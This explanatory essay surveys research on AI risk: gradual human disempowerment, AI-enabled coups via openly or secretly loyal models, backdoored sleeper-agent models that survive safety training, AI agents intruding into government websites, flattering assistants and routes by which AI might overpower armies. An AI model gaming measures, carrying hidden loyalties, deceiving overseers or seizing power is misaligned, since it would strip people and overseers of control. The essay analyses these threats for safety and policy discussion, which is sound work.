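Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first of the post's two scenarios concerns goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well for persuading Bob to vote for Alice, because one can try many messages and count the votes. It is much harder to use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure the answer. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of task by making trial and error far more powerful.

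Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 800 of them. An AI system has the job of reducing reported burglaries. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut reports to 720. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but it would halve the share that residents report and cut reports to 400. A system that tries both and keeps whichever gives the lower number will choose the form.

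*What failure looks like* extends this to whole institutions. Companies pursuing profit would eventually make it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors trying to change the world with their wealth would end up with advisers who convince them that they have succeeded. People would notice some of these failures and improve the measures, but that job would also become too complicated for them, so they would hand it to AI and judge the results by yet another measure.

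Christiano also explains why people might not notice the decline. A treasury minister who closes colleges does so knowingly, but a mayor might not realise anything is wrong when burglary figures have halved, because the policy seems to be working. In the discussion below the post, Christiano also said that this stage could be brief, with AI systems taking control by force perhaps a year or so after people lost the ability to steer events. A gradual loss of influence could therefore be the first stage of a takeover by force.

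Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) centres on competition between companies. In its main story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, because they can close deals faster. Critch calls this group of companies the *Production Web*. It can run without any outside company, and for a long time it supplies people with excellent cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that it has done harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web too heavily to stop it, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and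 oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, but the ending barely changes. He compares the situation to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. Persuading one company to slow down would likewise achieve little, since its rivals would take its customers. Critch's account adds a reason to aim remedies at the competition itself, for example through agreements that bind all the companies.

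Neither version depends on Kulveit's premise that institutions serve people because they need people. That premise makes the argument much broader. It applies to armies, courts and friendships as well as companies, and it predicts trouble even where nobody is optimizing for a bad measure and competition is weak.

### Would owners, voters or honest advisers stop it?

The most detailed criticism, an essay called *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, the people who own them receive all the income from their work. If they do earn wages, cheap copying would probably push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments could tax away more than half of the rest. People would therefore keep the money, and because they would still buy the films, news and companionship, they would also keep much of their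 influence over culture.

Kulveit and colleagues use an example from the writer Beren Millidge to show that ownership does not guarantee power when new wealth grows up elsewhere. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost to other people, so the example says little about whether human owners as a group would lose power to their machines. Christiano's investors are a better example. They own everything on paper but control very little, because they see their property only through advisers they cannot check.

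Even if the objection is right, it mainly means that people who own a great deal would be protected. The essay accepts this and suggests that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. In the country above, citizens would need to own about a sixth of all capital to receive $15,000 each from profits of $950 billion. That is a very large transfer, but afterwards their income would not depend on a yearly decision by the government. Citizens would have to secure the transfer while their votes and work still gave them influence.

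*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is mainly about whether voters would act in time. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as spectators of their own decline. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. He sees early signs of similar resistance in screenwriters' strikes over the use of AI, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. He adds that the workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's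 control of China's economy could each slow the process in ways that American institutions would not.

This is good evidence against a smooth decline, but weaker evidence that people would keep their influence. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also expects some workers to side with the AI industry because their livelihoods depend on it. Differences between countries may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least say.

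Waiting until the problem is obvious has some appeal because, as the essay points out, a gradual process leaves time to study it and people could use powerful AI to help. Christiano, interviewed by AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, gave the main reason to doubt this approach. Once AI systems do nearly everything, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI with no wish to see the change reversed. People trying to go back would need the cooperation of the systems they wanted to replace.

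Honest AI advisers might prevent things from going that far. In the essay's scenario, a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If developers have learned to make AI truthful, these people can ask where current policy is heading and be told that they will lose everything if it continues. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach an agreement, so it is hard to see why they would carry on.

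The essay then describes a scenario meant to answer its own objection. There are about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell those. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, perhaps that AI deserves its share of the world, and treat warnings as attacks from a rival camp. Honest advisers exist, but only a shrinking minority listens to them. The critic finds this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still improbable. Employees of AI companies would have strong reasons to want the truth for themselves, and a model that must be accurate wherever people can check it may also be accurate where they can't.

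### Does it need misaligned AI?

Several people who read Critch's story asked why the companies' AI would let it happen. They argued that an AI chief executive aligned with the shareholders should notice that they are running out of drinking water. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the AI would meet the board regularly to check that it was still doing what the members wanted. The meetings would make the company slower than its rivals, so the board would tell the AI to hold fewer, even after it had warned that its decisions would suit the members less well. Each board would wish that all the others would stop doing this.

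Small losses of this kind can add up. If each round of delegation preserved 99 per cent of what the owners wanted, a hundred rounds would preserve about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the drift along the way, which critics doubt. Carl Shulman argued in reply to Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, and that if they had already lost the power to do so, things would quickly get much worse. On this view, gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in the least likely case, where AI stays slightly misaligned for decades.

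Christiano partly agrees with the critics about what his story requires. It describes what happens if developers fail to make AI that tries to do what its users want, and when he wrote it he thought they would more likely succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because society as a whole could drift even if every system did its job correctly. In the imagined country, for example, AI that faithfully balanced the budget would recommend closing the colleges.

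That example also shows the limit of the claim, since the minister is still in charge and gets what he asked for. The critic concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. The critic thought cases in which everyone loses influence even though alignment is solved were about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critch, by contrast, estimated in 2024 that there was an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

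The dispute matters less to most people than it seems to. If a few hundred owners and officials keep their power while everyone else permanently loses theirs, that is still domination, even if competition and indifference produced it rather than a coup. Honest advisers would have warned the owners and officials about threats to themselves, but those warnings would give them no particular reason to share their power. Ordinary people would need a different kind of protection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which draws the path as a flowchart from displaced workers to people who cannot afford to live, concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

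The critic also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI might govern better, just as it is better to have a good surgeon operate than to operate on oneself. The comparison works because a patient can refuse the operation or change surgeons. Handing decisions to AI becomes disempowerment when people can no longer take them back.

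### Work, delegation and dependence so far

Delegation to AI is growing quickly. In one of the few attempts to measure it, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months. In October, CBS News remarked that big technology companies seemed to release new AI assistants almost daily. But people can delegate a task and keep authority over it. Anthropic's managers can still take work away from Claude, and someone who lets an assistant do the shopping can go back to doing it themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki add that officials could also keep formal authority but lose the ability to use it effectively, if a series of reasonable decisions weakened the institutions through which people object or change course.

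Employment figures don't reliably show whether people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which AI takes over more and more tasks until it does them all. Wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete, so good wages in 2026 would be little reassurance. Heavy job losses wouldn't prove that people had lost influence either. Pensioners do no paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. However, pensioners live in a society that depends on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

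Human control also depends on whether jobs go to AI alone or to people using it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. A clerk who loses her job to a colleague with a chatbot loses income, but a person still does the work and can refuse an order.

The same study looks for disempowerment in individual conversations. It counts a person as disempowered if he comes away with a distorted view of reality, makes value judgments that are not really his own, or acts on them. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to end his marriage, and acts against what he cares about, has lost something important. The study does not treat deferring to AI as a problem in itself, as when someone follows a chatbot's advice about a leaking tap. Many cases like the marriage would be a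 serious harm, and could make voters easier to manipulate. They would not show that the public had lost control over companies or the state, which the study treats as a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues list measurements that would come closer, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision and how much elections still change policy. They do not know at what level any of these would become dangerous. A more direct test would be to try taking control back. For example, a city that uses AI to decide benefit claims could switch it off for a month each year. If the staff could still decide the claims, the city would have only delegated the work. If they could not, the city would learn how many people it needed to retrain, and whether its budget, its contracts or the AI's supplier prevented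 it from taking the work back.

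## Could a few people use AI to dominate everyone else?

Gradual disempowerment could leave a few hundred owners and officials in charge even though none of them set out to rule. A small group could also seek that position deliberately, using AI that obeys it. Success would require a large shift in power. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income today and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls power concentration "extreme" only when a few people severely disempower the majority and the new order becomes entrenched. This definition excludes a monopoly that courts could break up or a dictatorship that its subjects could still overthrow.

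### Why rulers have needed so many people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed the civil servant Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, and workers began a general strike that stopped the trains and cut off the electricity. Officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 coup leaders in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

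Rulers depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. This spreads some power through a society whatever its constitution. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build their argument on this dependence in their 2025 study of AI-enabled coups.

Obedient AI could end this dependence, because robots would fire when ordered, and automated railways and ministries would keep running through a general strike. A ruler could also replace the people who had helped him take power. Dictators usually have to reward their generals and secret policemen, and have good reason to fear them. Machines that followed orders would need no reward and would not plan a coup, so the new regime might last much longer than earlier dictatorships.

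Expectations also matter in a coup. An officer who thinks the plotters will lose has good reason to stay in barracks, and if enough officers think so, the plotters do lose. Plotters therefore tend to seize the broadcasting station early, to convince officers that the coup is succeeding. Machines built to obey would carry out their orders regardless of who looked likely to win.

The argument assumes that AI can do all these jobs. Kapp would have needed systems that could run power stations and a bank as well as patrol Berlin. A ruler who had automated only the army might win a coup and still depend on millions of people afterwards, so seizing power could become possible well before lasting domination does.

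### Loyal, secretly loyal or exclusive

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that one could occur even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

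The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. A president might start by urging the armed forces to buy autonomous weapons quickly because a rival country is doing so. The military would normally be cautious, but fear of falling behind could lead it to shorten testing. The president then insists that the weapons give priority to his orders as commander-in-chief, despite legal limits on what he may command. Years later he loses an election, refuses to leave and orders the machines to surround the parliament. A human officer might have alerted a judge, but the machines obey him. A president could also use loyal AI without involving the army, by having it watch his opponents, censor their newspapers and produce his propaganda until no one could challenge him.

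*Secret loyalty* is harder to notice. A secretly loyal system appears to serve the law and its users but covertly advances one person's interests. The head of an AI company could introduce it in stages. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and tells it to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. The armed forces then buy weapons and communications equipment that run on one of these models. They test everything carefully, but the company's technology is far ahead of the testers', so they find nothing before he orders the systems to act. Rogue agents could capture a company by similar steps without any human telling them to.

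A hacker outside the company might also plant a loyalty that its leaders knew nothing about, by altering the training code or impersonating a trusted employee.

There is already some evidence that developers can hide a disposition in a model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest models. Someone plotting to create a secret loyalty would also train it in on purpose, so the common objection that researchers planted the bad behaviour deliberately has little force here. A stronger objection is that reacting to a date is very simple. A useful secret loyalty would have to survive several generations of models, stay hidden from people looking for it, and lead the model to recognise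 an opportunity that nobody had described in advance.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might keep a new model to themselves, citing security, while automated AI research widens their project's lead over its rivals. They could then have it design weapons without engineers who might alert the authorities, or hack the army's existing robots. They might not need to capture many, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters stopped the rest of the army from intervening. Exclusive access would also help with a more traditional seizure of power, since the model could plan political strategy and search the constitution for loopholes.

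The three factors can reinforce one another. In a story accompanying the study, the US government puts all advanced AI development under one director, Dr Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI loyal to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and soon the army's drones and tanks are too. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He takes each step out of a fear that many people would share, though he did not start out wanting to be a dictator.

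### How a coup differs from an AI takeover

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's basic model has three steps, and so does the corresponding model of an AI takeover.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

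The two paths differ mainly in the second step. The last step could involve the same hacking, weapons and deceived officials in both cases, and only the beneficiary would differ. Evidence that AI could defeat an army therefore makes both paths more probable. Some precautions also work against both. An inspector who searches a model for hidden goals may find one whether it arose by accident in training or an executive planted it, and records of what AI is doing inside a company could expose either kind of plot.

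Alignment, in the sense of making AI reliably do what the people in control of it intend, would prevent a takeover by the AI itself at the second step. It would not stop a small group from controlling the AI, and it would make the group's last step easier, because the group would not have to worry that the AI would keep the power it won. For example, a general could order a fleet of perfectly obedient drones to surround the parliament and count on them to do it.

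Developers could instead try to build AI that refuses to help with coups, much as today's models refuse to help build bombs. In the online discussion of the study, one participant objected that AI with firm values of its own might be impossible to correct, leaving humanity stuck with those values if they turned out to be bad. The participant preferred AI that people can always adjust, even though a plotter would want that too. Another replied that some values seem unavoidable. As models become more capable, a rule against helping with coups has to cover more and subtler ways of helping, so training a model to follow it increasingly means teaching the model what a legitimate government is.

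Refusals also protect people only if nobody has a version of the model without them. AI companies often make a "helpful-only" version, which does whatever it is told, to test what a model can do. An executive with that version would have an obedient workforce, even if the public version refused harmful requests. A participant in the discussion suggested never making a helpful-only version. Davidson thought this plausible and added that a company could remove particular refusals for particular tests and delete the altered model afterwards.

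A more uncomfortable possibility raised in the same discussion is that a coup might save humanity from something worse. If rule by a few people would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, a coup that ended the race to build AI would reduce the expected loss if the chance of AI takeover was above 10 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance, for example, the expected loss would fall from 30 to 10 per cent of the future's value.

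One answer is that a successful coup would suggest that the AI's developers had done well at alignment and that an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. AI capable of overthrowing a state could have kept power, but handed it to its master instead. If the chance of an AI takeover was really 5 per cent, the coup doubled the expected loss. But the handover might be temporary, because a misaligned system could find a human ruler useful for a while, perhaps in dealing with other countries, and discard him later. A coup attempt would also give misaligned AI an excellent opportunity, because most people would oppose the plot and the plotters could hardly ask them to supervise the AI.

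Davidson also disputes the starting figure. He has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

### Who is most likely to succeed?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate, from November, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so it is not the overall probability. If there were a 50 per cent chance of both conditions holding, those scenarios would contribute about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability, and the contribution from all other scenarios would have to be added.

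The conditions also make it hard to compare the figure with estimates of AI takeover, which mostly concern scenarios where alignment fails. The limit of 25 people matters too, because it would include the 24-member Politburo that China's Communist Party chose in 2022 but exclude a ruling council of 40, even though life under either might be much the same for everyone else.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This route avoids much of what makes a coup difficult, because an autocrat usually controls the courts, newspapers and elections already. His remaining task is to get far enough ahead of other countries that they cannot resist him.

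In the other large route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The leader would supply armed forces and legal authority, and the company would supply the advanced AI that the leader cannot build. Working together would also remove each side's main reason to expose the other.

nonplus gives routes involving the leader of an AI company only about 8 per cent. The main reason is that the company's own government could notice its growing strength and intervene.

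All these figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, about smaller questions, and the stated ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake, but small errors in the parts multiply. If a plot has to overcome four obstacles and has a 60 per cent chance at each, it succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. Its chance of success falls to 6 per cent if the chance at each obstacle is 50 per cent, and rises to 24 per cent if it is 70. Few people could confidently say which is right for a coup that has no precedent. The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the total, because it depends on reasons that others can examine, above all the claim that governments would stop a company.

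A head of government might not need a coup. Hadshar, whom Qureshi quotes, thinks elections could continue but cease to matter, because an elite with very powerful AI would work around them. Such a change would have no dramatic moment when people knew they had to resist.

### Could one company overpower a state?

Ajeya Cotra (2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*) thinks a company might use AI to dominate everyone else if AI improves fast enough. Cotra first argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software companies already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for them to follow, and the police may need drones to stop murderers who use drones.

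This arrangement works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'. That was true in June, when Cotra was writing, because the leading companies had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could mean a vast difference in ability. If ability doubled every week, as in the earlier example, a three-month lead would make one project's AI about 8,000 times as capable as its rival's. No other company's AI could then protect people from the leader's, and they might have to rely, as Cotra puts it, on Claude to protect them from Claude.

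The company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government until the police and the armed forces relied on it completely. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, this would be like a government staffed entirely by double agents. Or the company could keep its AI to itself and use a huge workforce of superintelligent AI to develop new weapons. Cotra thinks it plausible that these weapons could seriously threaten even the US military.

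These strategies depend on AI improving quickly. If its ability doubled only once a year, the lead would be small and rivals' AI could still provide a defence. The second strategy also requires the company to build its weapons in a factory, which is harder to hide than a computer program.

Cotra is interested in two remedies. One is to require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. A government or a rival could then buy whatever the company's own staff had, so the company would lose its exclusive access. But it could still run more copies. With a million copies, it would get a hundred times as much work done as a government that could afford only ten thousand. The rule would also put models that are very good at hacking on the market, unless companies waited to use them internally until defenders had prepared. That delay might be welcome, but companies would resist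 it.

Her other remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. This is meant to prevent both open and secret loyalties. It would work better against an executive than against a president, who can change the law, appoint the judges who interpret it or declare an emergency.

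Both remedies need a third party to check that companies comply. An inspector could find out fairly easily whether a model was for sale. The more important check, showing that the model had no hidden loyalty, would be much harder, especially if the only AI clever enough to help came from the same company.

A more obvious approach would be to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra notes that this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover. A company six months ahead can spend three months studying a model that worries it and still keep its lead, which a company two weeks ahead can't do. Close competition therefore protects people from the company but makes the AI itself more dangerous. The right gap would also be hard to engineer, because no regulator can control exactly when each company makes its discoveries.

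A reader of Cotra's essay asked whether it would be better not to let AI match people at AI research. That would avoid the choice, but all the leading companies would have to stop, and the countries they work in would have to agree. Another reader thought it more likely that governments would take over AI companies, wholly or in part, and officials would decide what the models were loyal to, in which case the danger would come from the state.

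### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The strongest evidence that a government can discipline an AI company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

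*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is close to Cotra's worry about double agents, so at least one government has noticed the problem and acted on it while the company was still far too weak to resist. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. As of mid-November, the appeals court's ruling stood.

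The case only partly supports the claim that governments can stop companies. Anthropic was openly negotiating over a contract, whereas a company planning to seize power would presumably agree to everything and keep quiet. Such a designation also affects only what the Pentagon and its suppliers may use, so the company can still train a stronger model. And the Pentagon was able to reject Claude because other companies offered comparable models. If one company were far ahead and the army already depended on it, the same penalty would hurt the army more than the company.

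Checks on power may also work too slowly to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. Amodei runs one of the companies that AI laws would restrain, but his complaint that they come too slowly is not obviously self-serving. Hadshar has a similar worry about checks and balances in general, since they evolved over centuries to work at human speed. However, a government does not need a new law to send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity, as long as it learns soon enough that something is wrong.

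A government that has the power to supervise companies may not use it. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. It names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen, a critic of the agreement, points out that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had got into websites belonging to the Commerce Department and the financial regulator earlier in the year. A government that learns about such intrusions from the company afterwards is poorly placed to notice a plot.

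In the dispute, Anthropic was trying to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which a head of government would need in order to govern without the cooperation of soldiers and citizens. The government insisted on having no such limits. This does not mean that anyone in the government was planning a coup. Officials can reasonably object to a private company deciding how an elected government defends the country, and Cotra also thinks companies should not have the power of states. But a state's power to overrule any AI company protects it mainly against the routes to which nonplus gives 8 per cent, and could make the routes that involve a head of government easier.

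### Dividing control

Preventing both companies and presidents from seizing power would require that neither control enough AI to do it alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They want legislatures as well as ministries to employ people who understand the technology. They also advise against putting all advanced AI development into one national project, unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

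Buying from several suppliers protects an army less than it might seem to. Imagine that each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of having sold the army machines with secret loyalties. With one supplier, the whole force has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least two are compromised is only 2.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one is rises to 27.1 per cent. If a third of the army could carry out a coup alone, buying from three suppliers would increase the risk of one. Using several suppliers works only if the other two-thirds of the army would intervene to stop the coup, so the army has to prepare them to do so.

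According to the study, a leader who wanted power could try to remove such safeguards first, but some would be difficult for one person to remove, such as limits built into the AI that a company supplies. Safeguards might also keep some leaders from wanting a coup at all, since they may consider one only when they see a clear opportunity. While no one knows who will be in a position to seize power, even very powerful people have a reason to want protection from one another.

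Fear of a coup can also make one more likely. A participant in the online discussion described leaders who respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and speeding up the race with other countries. Each could believe he was preventing a coup by the other side. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a leader from one who was preparing a coup himself.

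## Could AI systems overcome armies and governments?

Physical force is an obstacle on several of the paths. A coup needs soldiers or machines that will carry it out, and an AI system that seized power for itself would also have to deal with soldiers. A superintelligence, a huge population of ordinary systems and a group of rogue agents that had captured their developer would all face governments that can send troops to a data centre. If armies are very hard to overcome, all of these paths become less likely.

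*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) makes the case that they are. Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, accepts that agents hacking companies are a serious concern, but doubts that this will lead to AI overthrowing governments by force. AI would have to want to do so and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the power. Steckler grants the first condition for the sake of argument and describes three approaches that AI might combine:

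- It could take over existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the armed forces had built themselves and handed over to AI.
- It could build its own weapons, in factories that it had built or captured, or by persuading people to make them.
- It could induce armed forces to stand down, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist.

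### Taking over existing weapons

Steckler argues against the first approach mainly on the grounds that an army has a large amount of equipment, which people guard and operate and most of which is not connected to the internet. The United States has more than 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and guns. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

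The drones that armies now call "AI-enabled" would not help an AI much either. Pilots fly most of them, and the software does a few narrow jobs. Someone has to switch a small drone on by hand, and a crew has to load a larger one onto a catapult. Before AI could capture an army this way, the army would have to replace much of its equipment with machines that are still theoretical.

Armies rarely replace anything quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler's earlier paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), identified eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants.

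War may also be an unusually bad setting for automation. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works in favourable institutional conditions, which war may not provide. For example, a delivery company's software can assume that the addresses on its parcels are real, while military software has to deal with an enemy who uses decoys and jams its signals.

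### What a break-in achieves

AI systems are getting better at hacking much faster than armies replace their equipment. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

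The models had some advantages a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It scored 52 per cent on tasks that involved evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Evasion would matter far more on a network with active defenders.

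Even a perfect break-in of a military network would not give AI command of an army, because people still have to carry out the orders. If an intruder sent a tank battalion a false order to surround the parliament, its commander could telephone a superior to check, and the crews could refuse to go. After a few such orders, officers would stop trusting the network. They should be able to manage without it, since Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity.

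An intruder could still do great damage by disrupting fuel deliveries, stealing war plans or finding material to blackmail generals with. It could also alter the information that an army's software uses. If officers bomb whatever the software recommends, an intruder who controls the recommendations can direct the bombing without giving any orders. How much a break-in matters therefore depends on how carefully people check their computers' output.

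### Building weapons in secret

An AI system that built its own weapons instead of capturing existing ones would need factories. Steckler expects that overcoming such physical bottlenecks would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that the usual scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough hacker can break into. A machine civilisation would need enormous quantities of material from all over the globe, and moving it takes time however clever the planner is. People would probably also notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

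This objection is strong against an AI system that works alone and in secret, but much weaker if a government wants the factories. If the defence ministry orders a drone plant, nobody has to hide it, and the ministry will help it get steel and electricity. Kaveh is also mainly arguing against extinction by 2030. An AI system that sought to rule could leave miners and lorry drivers at their jobs, so it would not have to replace the world's supply chains.

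Slow procurement protects an army from capture, but it is a disadvantage against an AI that can produce far better weapons. According to Lawfare, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think humanity would stand no more chance against a superintelligence than cavalry from 1825 would against a modern army. The US cavalry's horses in 1940 were immune to hacking but would have been little use against tanks. How well old equipment protects people therefore depends on how soon AI could produce something far better. MIRI expects engineered microorganisms and tiny machines to make this quick, whereas Steckler and Kaveh expect physical constraints to keep it slow.

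### Inducing soldiers to stand down

The remaining approach needs few weapons or none. AI might use threats, blackmail or persuasion to get a president to call off the troops. But according to Steckler, the troops also have to comply, and coup plotters have often found that they won't. A president who told the army to stay away from a data centre full of rogue agents would have to give the generals a reason. Still, getting soldiers to do nothing is easier than getting them to fire on a crowd, and an order to wait for more information can sound sensible.

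AI could also try to gain control of nuclear weapons and threaten to use them. Old equipment makes this harder, since a system that runs on floppy disks is hard to reach over the internet. But AI might not need to control the missiles if it could deceive the people who do. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm because a real attack would have involved far more. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asks in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez whether an AI in Petrov's place would have been wise enough to do the same.

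A nuclear war would probably leave little to rule, so an AI system that wanted to dominate humanity would gain more by threatening one than by starting one. The threat would have to be credible, though, and governments have faced nuclear threats from one another for decades without surrendering.

### How much do the obstacles add up to?

Steckler admits that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome many, and that overcoming them all is improbable. If a takeover requires five conditions and each has a 48 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold is about 2.5 per cent.

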